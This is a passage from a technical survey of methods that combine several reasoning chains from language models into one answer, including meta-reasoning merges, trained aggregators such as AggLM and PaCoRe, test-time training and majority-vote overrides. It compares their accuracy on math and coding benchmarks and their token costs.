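The restated explanation still has some value, because voting doesn't produce one. Four of the researchers graded 600 explanations and found 82% highly relevant to the question and fewer than 3% irrelevant. When an explanation was highly relevant, they reached MCR's answer from it alone about 90% of the time. However, MCR's average score on those questions was only 64.9, so a clear and relevant explanation often accompanied a wrong answer.

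### Where the merge goes wrong

Yoran and colleagues also examined 700 answers that the scoring had marked wrong, 100 from each set, and allowed more than one cause per error. Many were acceptable. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, a third or more were valid answers to ambiguous questions or to questions with an outdated or mistaken official answer.

Other errors began in the chains themselves, before the meta-reasoning step, and combining chains cannot reliably supply a fact that all of them lack. In 39% of the errors on Fermi, no chain contained the sub-questions needed for the answer. On 2WikiMQA, Feverous and Bamboogle, about a third of the errors began with an irrelevant search result, after which the model made up an answer to the sub-question.

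The remaining errors came from the merge itself. In 8 to 20% of the errors, depending on the dataset, the list contained the material for a correct explanation but the meta-reasoner wrote a wrong one. A correct explanation followed by a wrong answer accounted for 40% of the errors on QuaRTz and none on Bamboogle.

The share of errors that contradictions between chains contributed to ranged from 4% on Fermi to 24% on Bamboogle. One question asked for the father of the father of modern Hebrew, who is Eliezer Ben-Yehuda. One entry in the list named Abraham and another named Yehuda Leib, the correct answer, but the meta-reasoner chose Abraham. The list contained no retrieved text, so the meta-reasoner had only the knowledge stored in its parameters to choose between them. Sampling more chains increases the chance that one contains the right fact, but it also adds more false statements that the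 meta-reasoner has to reject.

### Choosing between chains by their quality

Two methods from the same period still pick one of the existing answers, but they have a model read the chains first. Universal Self-Consistency (Chen et al., 2023) prompts a model to read all the responses and select the most consistent one. Loo's tests of Gemini models used a similar step. Having a model choose extends voting to answers that a program can't match word for word, but it still favors whatever most of the chains say, so it helps little when the most common answer is wrong.

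*Aggregation of Reasoning* (Yin, Sun et al., 2024) instead had the model grade the reasoning. In one example, the simple and compound interest on 5,000 rupees over two years differ by 72 rupees, and the question asks for the interest rate. The difference equals 5,000 × (r/100)², so the rate r is 12%. Five chains gave 10%, 12%, 6%, 6% and 8%, so a vote returns 6%.

Their method, AoR, begins with 20 chains and groups them by final answer. The model scores the chains within each group against one another, and AoR keeps up to three good ones per group. The model then compares one representative chain for each answer over three rounds, and the answer with the highest average score wins. If its lead over the runner-up is less than two points, AoR samples five more chains and evaluates again, up to 40 chains. Each answer gets one place in the final comparison, however many chains support it, so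 a well-argued answer from a single chain can beat a wrong answer that many chains share.

The researchers tested AoR with GPT-3.5 on several kinds of reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, it scored 75.9%, compared with 68.7% for a 40-chain vote. Across six sets of math problems, the average score rose from 87.5% to 90.6%. AoR cost 20% less than the 40-chain vote on AQuA because it stopped early on easy questions.

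AoR's potential depends on how often at least one chain reaches the right answer. This happened in more than 80% of the cases where a vote failed, and in more than 95% on AQuA. The AQuA figure overstates how much AoR could gain, because with five options per question, at least one chain will often reach the correct one by luck. Chains with sound reasoning are rarer, and AoR needs one to choose correctly for the right reason.

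### HeavySkill

Newer models can read much longer inputs, so researchers no longer need to group chains or merge them five at a time. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled eight or sixteen chains, shortened them to fit the model's input limit, shuffled them and put them all in one prompt. They warned the model that the most common answer may be wrong, and told it to compare the chains and solve the problem again only if none of them seemed right. They also wrote the procedure as a plain-text file that coding agents such as Claude Code can load and follow.

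They generated four merges for each question and averaged their accuracy. The table shows the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 competition problems, with eight chains per problem.

| Model | One chain | Vote | Merge | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.8% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
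| GLM 4.6 | 74.1% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 67.3% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% |

Merging beat voting for five of the seven models, but the gain was large only for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for which voting was no better than a single chain. Voting raised the other models' scores by 4 to 7 points, and merging added at most 2 more. The vote scores are also noisier, because the table compares one vote per problem with an average of four merges.

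Other tests gave similarly mixed results. On GPQA Diamond, merging eight chains beat voting by 3 to 5 points for GLM 4.6, Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5. Voting scored below a single chain for all three models, so merging beat a single chain by only 1 to 2 points. On 30 problems from a 2025 Harvard-MIT competition, Qwen3-32B scored 73.3% with a vote over eight chains and 60.8% with a merge, a difference of about four problems. When chains could run Python code, merging beat a four-chain vote in five of six comparisons, by up to 15 points.

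A larger experiment tested whether merging can find the right answer when only a minority of chains are correct. Using a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers sampled 16 chains for each of 10,000 problems and then merged them. Among the problems where fewer than half of the chains were right, merging corrected more than 500 and left about 1,400 unsolved. Where most chains were right, the merge was right more than 98% of the time, and only about 30 problems got worse. Merging could therefore recover some questions whose most common answer was wrong, which a vote cannot do.

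The researchers compared four ways of choosing which chains to merge from a pool of 256 per problem: at random, for variety, for length, and by whether they shared the most common answer. Chains that shared the most common answer gave the most accurate merges by a clear margin. Choosing for variety did no better than choosing at random, and choosing the longest chains did worst. This suggests that part of a merge's accuracy comes from the same consensus that a vote measures.

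Reading chains also seems to require less skill than solving the problem. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves 12.8% of the 2025 AIME problems on its own, but its merges were still more accurate than the average chain it read. Feeding the merges back in for up to three further rounds raised average accuracy, but it made the outputs less varied and reduced the chance that at least one was right.

Merging did much less for programming and open-ended writing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 69.7% per chain and 69.2% per merge. Wang, Guo and colleagues report 85.5%, but that counts a problem as solved if any of the four merges was right, and a user can't know in advance which one is. Their results also include an impossible entry, in which Kimi K2's average merge scores higher than its best of four. On Arena-Hard, which rates chat responses by preference, merging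 made no difference or lowered the score slightly.

### One answer from several streams

A model rarely writes the same program or report twice, so voting usually can't select an answer. An alternative is to combine the chains token by token as the model writes the answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, using models that mark where their reasoning ends and their answer begins.

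The model first writes K separate chains of reasoning. It then starts one shared answer. For each new token, it reads the question, one chain and the answer so far, and scores every possible next token. It does this once for each chain, and a program averages the K sets of scores:

z̄ = (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

The program converts the averages into probabilities in the usual way, draws one token and adds it to the shared answer. All K copies of the model then continue from that token. Each chain stays in its own input, so the method doesn't need a prompt long enough to hold all of them.

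Averaging the scores favors tokens that are plausible in both chains more strongly than averaging the probabilities does. Suppose one chain gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Averaging the probabilities gives B 0.39. Averaging the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling, which gives B 0.72. On the 2025 AIME, averaging probabilities was worse than averaging scores in every comparison. One small model scored 32.7% with averaged probabilities and 46.0% with averaged scores.

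Score averaging performed about as well as voting on problems where answers can be counted. With eight chains on AIME, Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% with score averaging and 74.0% with voting, while a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3% with score averaging and 46.7% with voting.

Merging chains helps less on programming than the best results suggest. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, the model DeepCoder-14B improved from 20.7% to 29.0% when the researchers sampled 64 chains and merged the two shortest. Over the full set of problems, however, 12 of the 30 combinations of five models and six merging methods scored below a single chain. Merging eight chains from Qwen3-8B lowered its score from 57.1% to 53.2%. The researchers highlighted the best setting for each model using the same problems on which they reported the score, so a user who had to choose a setting in advance should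 expect a smaller gain.

The quality of the chains mattered more for agents that search the web. On Xbench-DeepSearch, a set of research questions, merging eight runs raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score from 50.4% to 57.6% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter agent's from 26.4% to 5.4%. When most runs are poor, they dominate the average used to choose each token of the answer. The method also requires access to the model's scores for all candidate tokens, which limits it mainly to models that users run themselves.

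### Merging answers that contain many facts

A prompted merge can handle open-ended answers without access to the model's scores. *KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, uses one in an agent that answers questions by searching collections of documents. The agent works on a question several times in parallel. The same model then receives only the final answers and writes a new one, and it can search again if it needs more information. The system leaves out the steps because an agent's complete record would be very long, whereas MCR passes on the steps and discards the answers.

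The researchers scored the system on six benchmarks by checking how many of the expected facts each answer contained. The average score rose from 58.9 with one run to 64.1 with three, 67.5 with ten and 68.1 with twenty. They attribute the smaller gains after about fifteen runs to a shortage of new correct answers and to the growing length of the merge prompt.

Some of the largest gains came on questions with long answers. The benchmark PMBench has 57 questions about a company's internal notes, such as which customers raised a certain concern. Its answers contain about ten facts on average. Merging ten runs raised the score from 35.7 to 47.8. With five runs, the merged answer was better than all five individual answers 23.7% of the time.

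That rate is about ten times the 2 to 2.5% estimated for MCR on StrategyQA and Fermi, but the two studies measured different things. *KARL* compares scored answers, whereas Yoran and colleagues judged explanations manually. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Two runs that each find a different half of the customers can be merged into a complete list, but a yes-or-no answer has no parts to combine. The model averaged 2.1 turns per merge on PMBench, so some of the improvement may also come from further searching.

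Counting votes remained competitive with merging when answers were short. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer is a single name or fact, the researchers trained a small model to estimate whether a run would succeed. They used it to guide the search and to weight the votes of 17 runs. This scored 70.4, compared with 69.5 for merging 20 runs, but the voting system used a version of the agent trained only for that benchmark.

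### Parallel modes in commercial products

Several companies have built the two-stage design into their models or products, and they disclose different amounts about it. Databricks explains what its merging step takes as input and which tools it can use. Wang, Guo and colleagues, most of whom work on the LongCat models at the Chinese company Meituan, list LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and StepFun's PaCoRe among the systems that run independent chains and then reason over all of them.

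They also cite Google's Gemini as an example of the approach, but Google's announcement of its Deep Think mode doesn't explain how the system turns parallel hypotheses into one answer. It could take a vote, have a model write a merged answer, use a trained selector, or share partial results between chains during reasoning.

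## Training a model to merge solutions

MCR prompts a model to merge solutions without training it for that task. Zhao and colleagues compared this kind of untrained merging with a plain vote on the same sets of eight solutions. On AIME 2025, the untrained merger was right 44.9% of the time and the vote 45.9%. After they trained the merger on the task, the resulting model, which they call AggLM, reached 50.0%.

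### How AggLM learns

Training requires problems with known answers and several solutions to each. Zhao and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, using a high temperature of 1.5 to get variety, and divided them into 16 sets of eight. Eight full chains would not fit within the prompt's 16,384-token limit, so the merger reads only the short write-up that follows each chain's long reasoning.

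The prompt contains the problem, the eight solutions and a warning that all of them may be wrong. It instructs the model to treat the solutions as starting points, correct their mistakes and combine their useful ideas. The model then reasons and writes its own solution.

A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The reward doesn't depend on how the model used the eight solutions, so the model can copy one, repair one, or ignore them all and start again.

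The training algorithm, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write eight merges for the same set of solutions and compares each merge's reward with the average for all eight. If two are right, the average is 0.25, so each right merge is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the right merges more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that set.

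### Mixing hard sets with easy ones

Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if the most common answer among the eight solutions is wrong, and easy otherwise. Easy sets outnumbered hard ones by 2.7 to 1, so a model trained on all of them can get most of the rewards by repeating the most common answer. If the model trains only on hard sets, rewards become rare, and the training data includes no cases where the most common answer is right.

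The researchers kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows the accuracy of the trained merger on AIME 2025 and on the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 33.7% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 270 (all of them) | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| No training | 44.9% | 29.5% |

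On HMMT 2024, a model trained only on hard sets did worse than it had before the training. Adding a few easy sets fixed this, and varying their share from 5% to 50% made little difference.

AggLM could also have been trained on an eighth as many sampled solutions, about 640,000. With two sets of solutions per problem instead of sixteen, it scored 49.7% on AIME 2025, almost the same as the full version.

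### AggLM against votes and reward models

Another way to choose among solutions is to score them with a reward model, which is trained to read a solution and rate its quality as a number. Best-of-N selection returns the answer of the highest-scoring solution, and a weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods with AceMath, a pair of reward models for mathematics with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

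The test set was four contests of 30 problems each. The results are averages over 16 sets of eight solutions per problem, with four merges per set. The merging model had 1.7 billion parameters in every column below, but in two of the columns a stronger model with 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions.

| Method | 1.7B solutions, AIME 2025 | 8B solutions, AIME 2025 | 8B solutions, HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
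| One solution (pass@1) | 35.7% | 69.3% | 41.6% |
| Best-of-8, 7B reward model | 40.3% | 70.9% | 37.4% |
| Best-of-8, 72B reward model | 40.4% | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Weighted vote, 72B reward model | 38.5% | 66.0% | 37.6% |
| Untrained merge | 44.9% | 76.7% | 48.6% |
| Plain vote | 45.9% | 78.7% | 44.6% |
| AggLM | 50.0% | 79.7% | 53.0% |
| Oracle (pass@8) | 61.4% | 83.5% | 61.7% |

With solutions from the 1.7B model, AggLM beat the vote on all four contests by about 3 to 5 points. Each problem on a 30-problem contest counts for 3.3 points, so each gain amounts to one or two problems. On AIME 2025, the vote fell 15.5 points short of the oracle, and AggLM closed 4.1 points of that gap.

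AggLM beat majority voting on the 8B model's solutions without having trained on them, by less than a point on AIME 2024 and by 8.4 points on HMMT 2024. A small model can therefore improve a larger model's output even on problems it mostly can't solve itself. The 1.7B model solves only 22.5% of the HMMT 2024 problems in a single attempt.

Merging eight solutions with AggLM also beat voting over sixteen on every contest except AIME 2024. Voting over sixteen takes about 170,000 generated tokens per problem on AIME 2025, nearly twice as many as generating eight solutions and merging them. AggLM's advantage over voting was greatest when few solutions gave the most common answer, and the two methods did about equally well when most solutions agreed.

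To check whether the gain came from extra mathematics practice, the researchers also trained the solver on the same problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%. A single model trained to both solve and merge reached 49.4% when merging, almost as high as the model trained only to merge.

### Why the highest score is a poor guide

The reward models did worse than a plain vote in all three columns of the table, and worse than a random pick on HMMT 2024. The larger reward model was hardly better than the smaller one. The reward models beat the vote only when the solutions were poor. When the 1.7B model answered without its long reasoning, a single solution was right 11.8% of the time on AIME 2024. The vote scored 18.1%, the 72B reward model's picks 26.3% and AggLM 30.0%.

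Choosing the highest-scoring solution favors solutions with mistakenly high scores, and a larger pool contains more of them. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, report that best-of-N often comes close to perfect accuracy when the scores are perfect but degrades drastically with real reward models. They instead resample the pool many times, find the highest-scoring answer in each sample, and return the answer that wins most often. This improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, solver and reward model.

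A selector can also compare solutions side by side instead of scoring each one alone. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) prompted reasoning models to read summaries of the solutions and choose one, and reports modest gains over voting. To train a model for this, the team had a 32-billion-parameter model make a million such choices and kept the 565,000 in which it chose a correct solution. The method became unstable above 32 solutions, when the summaries no longer fit in one prompt. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning instead and found that a 1.7-billion-parameter selector consistently beat majority voting. Both methods return one of the existing solutions, so neither can exceed the oracle's accuracy.

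### Training the solver and the merger together

AggLM learns to merge whatever the solver produces, but the solver doesn't change. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained one model, ParaGator, on both jobs at once, with a different reward for each. Merges get the usual reward for a correct answer. First solutions get a reward based on pass@k, because the merger may need only one correct solution in the set.

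Under this reward, a correct solution gets 1. A wrong one gets partial credit, equal to the probability that a random group of k solutions that includes it also contains a correct one. For N solutions, of which W are wrong, the credit is

1 − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)

With eight solutions, two of them right, and k = 4, a wrong solution gets a reward of 1 − 10/35, or about 0.71. If all eight are wrong, it gets zero. The model therefore loses little reward for a failed attempt when another attempt succeeds, so it has room to try different approaches.

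The researchers compared this with training only the solver and with training only the merger, as AggLM does. All versions started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The contest scores are averages over three competitions, and the science scores come from a set of advanced mathematics and physics problems.

| Training | One solution, contests | After merging, contests | After merging, science |
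|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 51.4% | 48.8% |
| Solver only | 54.2% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Merger only (AggLM's method) | 47.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Both, ordinary reward | 53.2% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Both, pass@k reward (ParaGator) | 53.8% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

ParaGator was best on the contests, but the ordinary reward did slightly better on the science problems. Training only the solver and then merging by prompt also beat AggLM's method on both. With a limited training budget, improving the solutions may help more than improving the merger.

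Merging can also be repeated, using the merged solutions as the next set of inputs. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried this with two untrained 4B models, accuracy never rose above the first round's pass@4. Trained mergers could exceed it. Starting from a base model with no earlier reasoning training, AggLM's method reached 31.5% after three rounds, compared with a first-round pass@4 of 27.4%. However, each round generates new solutions, so the two results did not use equal compute.

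### PaCoRe: passing conclusions between rounds

Repeated merging lets a model use far more chains than fit in one prompt. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company StepFun built a system that does this with an 8-billion-parameter model.

In the first round, the model writes several independent chains. A program keeps only the final conclusion of each. In the next round, the model receives the question with these conclusions, labeled as reference responses, and writes new chains. In the last round, it writes a single chain, whose conclusion is the answer. The prompt stays short even when the earlier chains are long. When the researchers passed on the full chains instead, accuracy fell as the number of chains grew.

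The low setting uses four chains and one merge, and the medium setting uses 16 chains and one merge. The high setting uses 32 chains, then four merges, then a final merge of those four.

To train the model, Hu and colleagues stored 24 solutions per problem and showed it 16 to 24 of them at a time. They kept a math problem only if between one and eight of its stored solutions were right, so that copying the most common answer would rarely earn a reward. AggLM needed some easy sets, and this filter leaves some in, because a correct answer with eight votes out of 24 can still be the most common one. After 250 training steps, Hu and colleagues also dropped the problems that the model had come to solve always or never.

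The table shows accuracy on HMMT 2025 and the average number of tokens per problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, before merge training | 75.4% | 48,000 |
| Vote of 4 | 82.3% | 193,000 |
| Vote of 16 | 85.9% | 773,000 |
| Vote of 256 | 84.7% | 12.4 million |
| PaCoRe, low | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe, medium | 92.9% | 869,000 |
| PaCoRe, high | 94.5% | 1.8 million |
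| GPT-5, one chain | 93.2% | 16,000 |

Voting stopped improving at around sixteen chains, while PaCoRe kept gaining. At the medium setting, PaCoRe scored 7 points higher than a vote that used nearly as many tokens. The voting results use chains from the model before merge training, so some of the difference may come from the additional training. Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning on their training problems raised a different model's score on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, from 66.0% to 74.0%.

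The high setting also beat GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, but by less than one problem out of 30, and it used about 110 times as many tokens. Tokens from an 8B model are much cheaper, so it cost less than 110 times as much.

The benefit of training is clearer in programming. Before training, reading more solutions didn't improve results on LiveCodeBench, because the model ignored them and solved the problem from scratch. After training, accuracy rose from 70.6% for one chain to 75.8% at the low setting and 78.2% at the high setting. On Apex, a set of exceptionally hard contest problems, the high setting used 2.7 million tokens per problem and solved 2.3% of them, while a single chain solved none.

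### A second attempt or a real combination

During PaCoRe's training, the model became more likely to reach a correct answer in cases where every reference response was wrong. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned to rebuild valid solutions from faulty ones. But the model also makes a new attempt at the problem when it merges, so it could succeed without using the reference responses.

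*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this by having the same model solve each problem again without seeing any earlier solutions. The study used a 4B model that was not trained to merge solutions, on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. It grouped 472 sets of four solutions by how many of the four were correct.

| Right solutions in the set | Merge | Fresh attempt | Vote |
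|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, the merge solved 15.5% of the problems, while a fresh attempt solved 27.7%. Reading the wrong solutions therefore lowered the model's accuracy on these problems. Without the fresh attempt as a control, the 15.5% would look like successful repair.

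One likely reason is that the merger reasoned less on its own. With four wrong solutions in the prompt, it wrote an average of about 1,700 tokens, versus 8,300 for a fresh attempt. When the merge was wrong on AIME, it repeated one of the displayed answers 85% of the time. Fresh attempts gave the same wrong answers 37% of the time without seeing them. But solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the misleading answers can't be the whole explanation.

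The result for all-wrong sets depends on only about 20 problems where the two methods differed, and a trained merger might behave differently. Farmanfarmaian also built an artificial task in which two wrong solutions each supplied half of the answer. The merge solved 77% of these problems and a fresh attempt solved none, so the model can combine partial results when they are easy to find. The experiments on AggLM and PaCoRe did not include a fresh attempt on the all-wrong sets, so we can't tell how many of their recoveries came from combining solutions.

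### TTT-Consolidate: writing the chains into the model

TTT-Consolidate, the method in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, briefly trains the model on the chains just before the model answers, instead of putting them in the prompt. The training updates only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model, and leaves the model's own parameters fixed.

For a question Q with K chains, the method measures how improbable the adapted model finds the text of the chains:

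L(φ) = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(Rₖ,ₜ | Q, earlier tokens of chain k)

Here φ denotes the adapter's parameters and Rₖ,ₜ is token t of chain k. A few gradient steps, φ ← φ − α∇L(φ) with step size α, then adjust the adapter to make this text more probable. After these steps, the model receives only the question and writes a new solution. Its prompt is about 156 tokens long, compared with about 6,200 for a prompt that contains eight chains.

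On their own, these gradient steps mostly teach the model to imitate the chains, including their mistakes. A 1.7B model trained this way scored 5.0% on AIME 2026 when all the chains were wrong. The method therefore adds an outer training loop, which runs once in advance. For each training problem, the loop performs the gradient steps, has the adapted model predict a correct solution written by a stronger model, and measures the error. It then backpropagates this error through the gradient steps to adjust the adapter's starting values. Starting from the new values, training on a set of chains helps the model solve the problem. With both loops, the AIME 2026 score rose to 26.7%.

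The outer loop needs many groups of imperfect chains, so the researchers built a dataset called OpenParallelThinking. It has 12,810 math problems and 63,507 groups of chains from four models of different sizes. They filtered the groups to favor those in which most chains are wrong.

### Results on groups where voting fails

The evaluation used ten benchmarks with 1,645 questions in total. For each question, five models wrote eight solutions each, and the researchers picked a group of eight from the 40. All eight were wrong in one setting, and at most three were right in the other. The table shows average accuracy over the ten benchmarks for two sizes of merging model.

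| Method | 1.7B, none right | 1.7B, at most three right | 4B, none right | 4B, at most three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0% | 22.7% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Merge trained as in AggLM | 3.8% | 22.0% | 14.2% | 33.0% |
| Untrained merge | 13.0% | 25.8% | 19.6% | 35.0% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6% | 35.4% | 40.8% | 57.6% |
| One long chain, no solutions to read | 28.5% | 28.5% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

TTT-Consolidate scored far higher than every other method that used the groups. But the researchers chose groups on which a vote would fail, so the scores don't predict performance on an ordinary sample of eight chains. The weakest of the five models wrote 51% of the chains in the all-wrong groups. For questions that all 40 attempts got wrong, stronger models repaired some of the solutions using the known answer. Some groups with a correct minority may therefore include a solution that none of the five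 models could have written.

The last row of the table shows the scores of a single fresh chain of up to 16,000 tokens from the same model. When every input chain was wrong, the fresh chain scored 4.9 points higher than TTT-Consolidate for the smaller model and 5.9 points higher for the larger one. (The paper's text gives the second gap as 4.5, but the scores in its table differ by 5.9.) When some of the input chains could be right, TTT-Consolidate scored 7 points higher for the smaller model and 11 points higher for the larger one. A user can't tell which case applies without already knowing the answer.

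The chains affect the result. In controls, the full method averaged 22.0%, compared with 7.5% without the gradient steps and 4.0% with chains from other problems. Training a separate adapter on each chain and taking a vote over the eight answers gave 11.7%, so the method depends on training on the chains together. These controls all use a model that writes a fairly short solution without a long reasoning phase, so training on other models' chains may partly make up for reasoning that the model would otherwise do itself.

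Three stronger models also judged 100 of the solutions that TTT-Consolidate wrote from groups in which every solution was wrong. They classified 98 as improvements built from the inputs rather than near-verbatim copies. A correct solution found from scratch would also count as an improvement, so this test doesn't settle the question Farmanfarmaian raised.

By the paper's count, absorbing eight chains and writing the answer takes about as many arithmetic operations as sampling four more chains. On one graphics processor, this took 25 seconds, compared with 55 for a prompted merge with long reasoning. The method needed 22 gigabytes of memory instead of 16, because training steps store more intermediate results. It also requires direct access to the model's parameters, so it doesn't work with a model available only through a company's servers.

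### Rescues and regressions

A merger that never departs from the majority answer is no better than a vote. One that departs from it can turn wrong answers into right ones, but also the reverse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* counts the two kinds of change separately. An override replaces the majority answer with a different one. It is a rescue if the old answer was wrong and the new one is right, and a regression if the old answer was right and the new one is wrong. For N questions with O overrides, R rescues and D regressions,

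change in accuracy = (R − D)/N = (O/N) × (R/O − D/O)

Suppose a vote gets 78 of 100 questions right and a second method changes ten of its answers. If five changes correct a wrong answer (rescues), two replace a right answer with a wrong one (regressions), and three swap one wrong answer for another, accuracy rises by three points. Another method could make 20 rescues and 17 regressions for the same gain, but it would be a much riskier choice wherever a new error does more harm than an old one.

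The same accounting can be used to estimate when merging beats voting. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, merging beat voting by 15.5 points on sets with no right solution and by 51.6 on sets with exactly one, but trailed it by 7.3 on sets with two or more. If these three kinds of set make up 25%, 10% and 65% of a test, as they might on a hard one, merging gains about 4.3 points overall. On an easier test with shares of 15%, 5% and 80%, it loses about 0.9. These estimates are rough because the 7.3-point loss comes from only 14 problems on which the two methods differed, so it could be due to chance.

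*PoTRE* (2026) looked at questions where one of four agents had the right answer and a larger group outvoted it. Voting gets all of these questions wrong, but a prompted merge recovered the right answer in 22 to 41% of them. That rate doesn't measure the merge's net gain over voting, because it excludes questions where the majority was right and the merge changed the answer.

### Which kinds of second opinion help

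*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested several sources of new answers on 150 questions from five math contests. Majority votes over 16 chains from each of three open models were right 78.4% of the time on average. The correct answer appeared among the 16 chains for 87.7% of all questions, but for only 43% of those where the vote was wrong. More than half of the errors therefore could not be fixed by any method that chooses among the existing answers.

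Each method then produced eight new answers and overrode the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model added only 0.7 points when five of the eight had to agree, and it never overrode the vote when seven or eight had to. When the original vote was wrong, the new chains usually split between several answers or repeated the mistake.

Results were better when the model wrote programs to compute the answer and the researchers ran them. Requiring five of the eight results to match gave 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 questions. Requiring six gave 2.6 rescues and no regressions, a slightly larger net gain. Requiring all eight reduced the gain to 1.7 points, because the programs often failed to produce eight usable results.

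Answers from a second model helped if that model was stronger. When five answers had to match, stronger helpers raised accuracy by about 8.6 points on average. When only five or six answers had to match, weaker helpers turned more correct answers wrong than they corrected, although the overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Asking a stronger model for help may also make the weaker one unnecessary. The smallest model in the study scored 69.6% with its own vote, and overrides from the strongest, Qwen3-30B, raised this by 14 points. But a vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers, without the smaller model's 16 chains, scored 0.4 points higher than the combination. The other helper, gpt-oss-20b, also did better alone than in combination with the smallest model. Combining the two larger models gave at most a 2-point gain over Qwen3-30B alone, which is within the margin of error.

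In a separate test, a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the smallest model's five most common answers. This gained 4.9 points on one group of questions and lost 1.1 on another. The most reliable overrides came from a stricter procedure on GPQA Diamond, in which the smallest model wrote new solutions after seeing the candidate answers. The vote changed only when the new solutions unanimously favored an alternative. All 13 changes replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, but they came from 792 sets of chains, so the net gain was only about 1.6 points.

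## How many chains to sample and what they cost

The methods described so far range from AggLM, which generates about half as many tokens as a vote over sixteen chains, to PaCoRe, which can use more than a million tokens on one problem. Writing out the compute needed for a single question makes them easier to compare.

### The price and the wait

Suppose a system samples N chains with an average of L generated tokens each. The aggregator then reads s tokens from each chain and writes W tokens of its own. If an input token costs a fraction c of the price of an output token, the total price, counted in output tokens, is

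N × L + W + c × N × s

This leaves out the question itself, which is usually short. For a vote, W and s are both zero.

The waiting time, counted in tokens that the model has to write one after another, is

max(L₁, …, L_N) + W

if the hardware can run all the chains at once. If it can run only one at a time, the wait is N × L + W.

The slowest chain can be much longer than the average one. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 chains per question from four reasoning models. On math contests, the longest of the 20 had 30% to 71% more tokens than a random one.

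The table gives an example in which chains average 10,000 tokens. The longest of eight chains has 14,000 tokens, and the longest of 16 has 15,000. The aggregator reads a 1,000-token write-up of each chain and writes 3,000 tokens. Input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens.

| | One chain | Vote of 16 | 8 chains and a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 10,000 | 160,000 | 83,000 |
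| Tokens the aggregator reads | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Price, in output tokens | 10,000 | 160,000 | 85,000 |
| Wait, in sequential tokens | 10,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 |

The merge costs about half as much as the vote, but the user waits slightly longer. If the aggregator read the complete chains, it would take in 80,000 tokens, and the cost would rise to 103,000.

These waits assume spare hardware. In tests on 80-gigabyte graphics processors, *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* found that 128 parallel chains took only two to three times as long as one. Under a fixed time limit on one machine, extra chains can lower the score. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had five hours on a single processor for 50 olympiad-level problems in a contest called AIMO 3. The model gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average with eight attempts at each, and 26 with 32 attempts. More attempts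 left less time for each, and the accuracy of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%. The 32-attempt score comes from one run, but it is below all three eight-attempt scores of 28, 30 and 35.

### Why extra chains add less and less

Doubling the number of chains doubles the token cost, but chains from one model share many errors, so the extra chains add less information than independent ones would. A standard formula gives the number of independent chains equivalent to N correlated ones.

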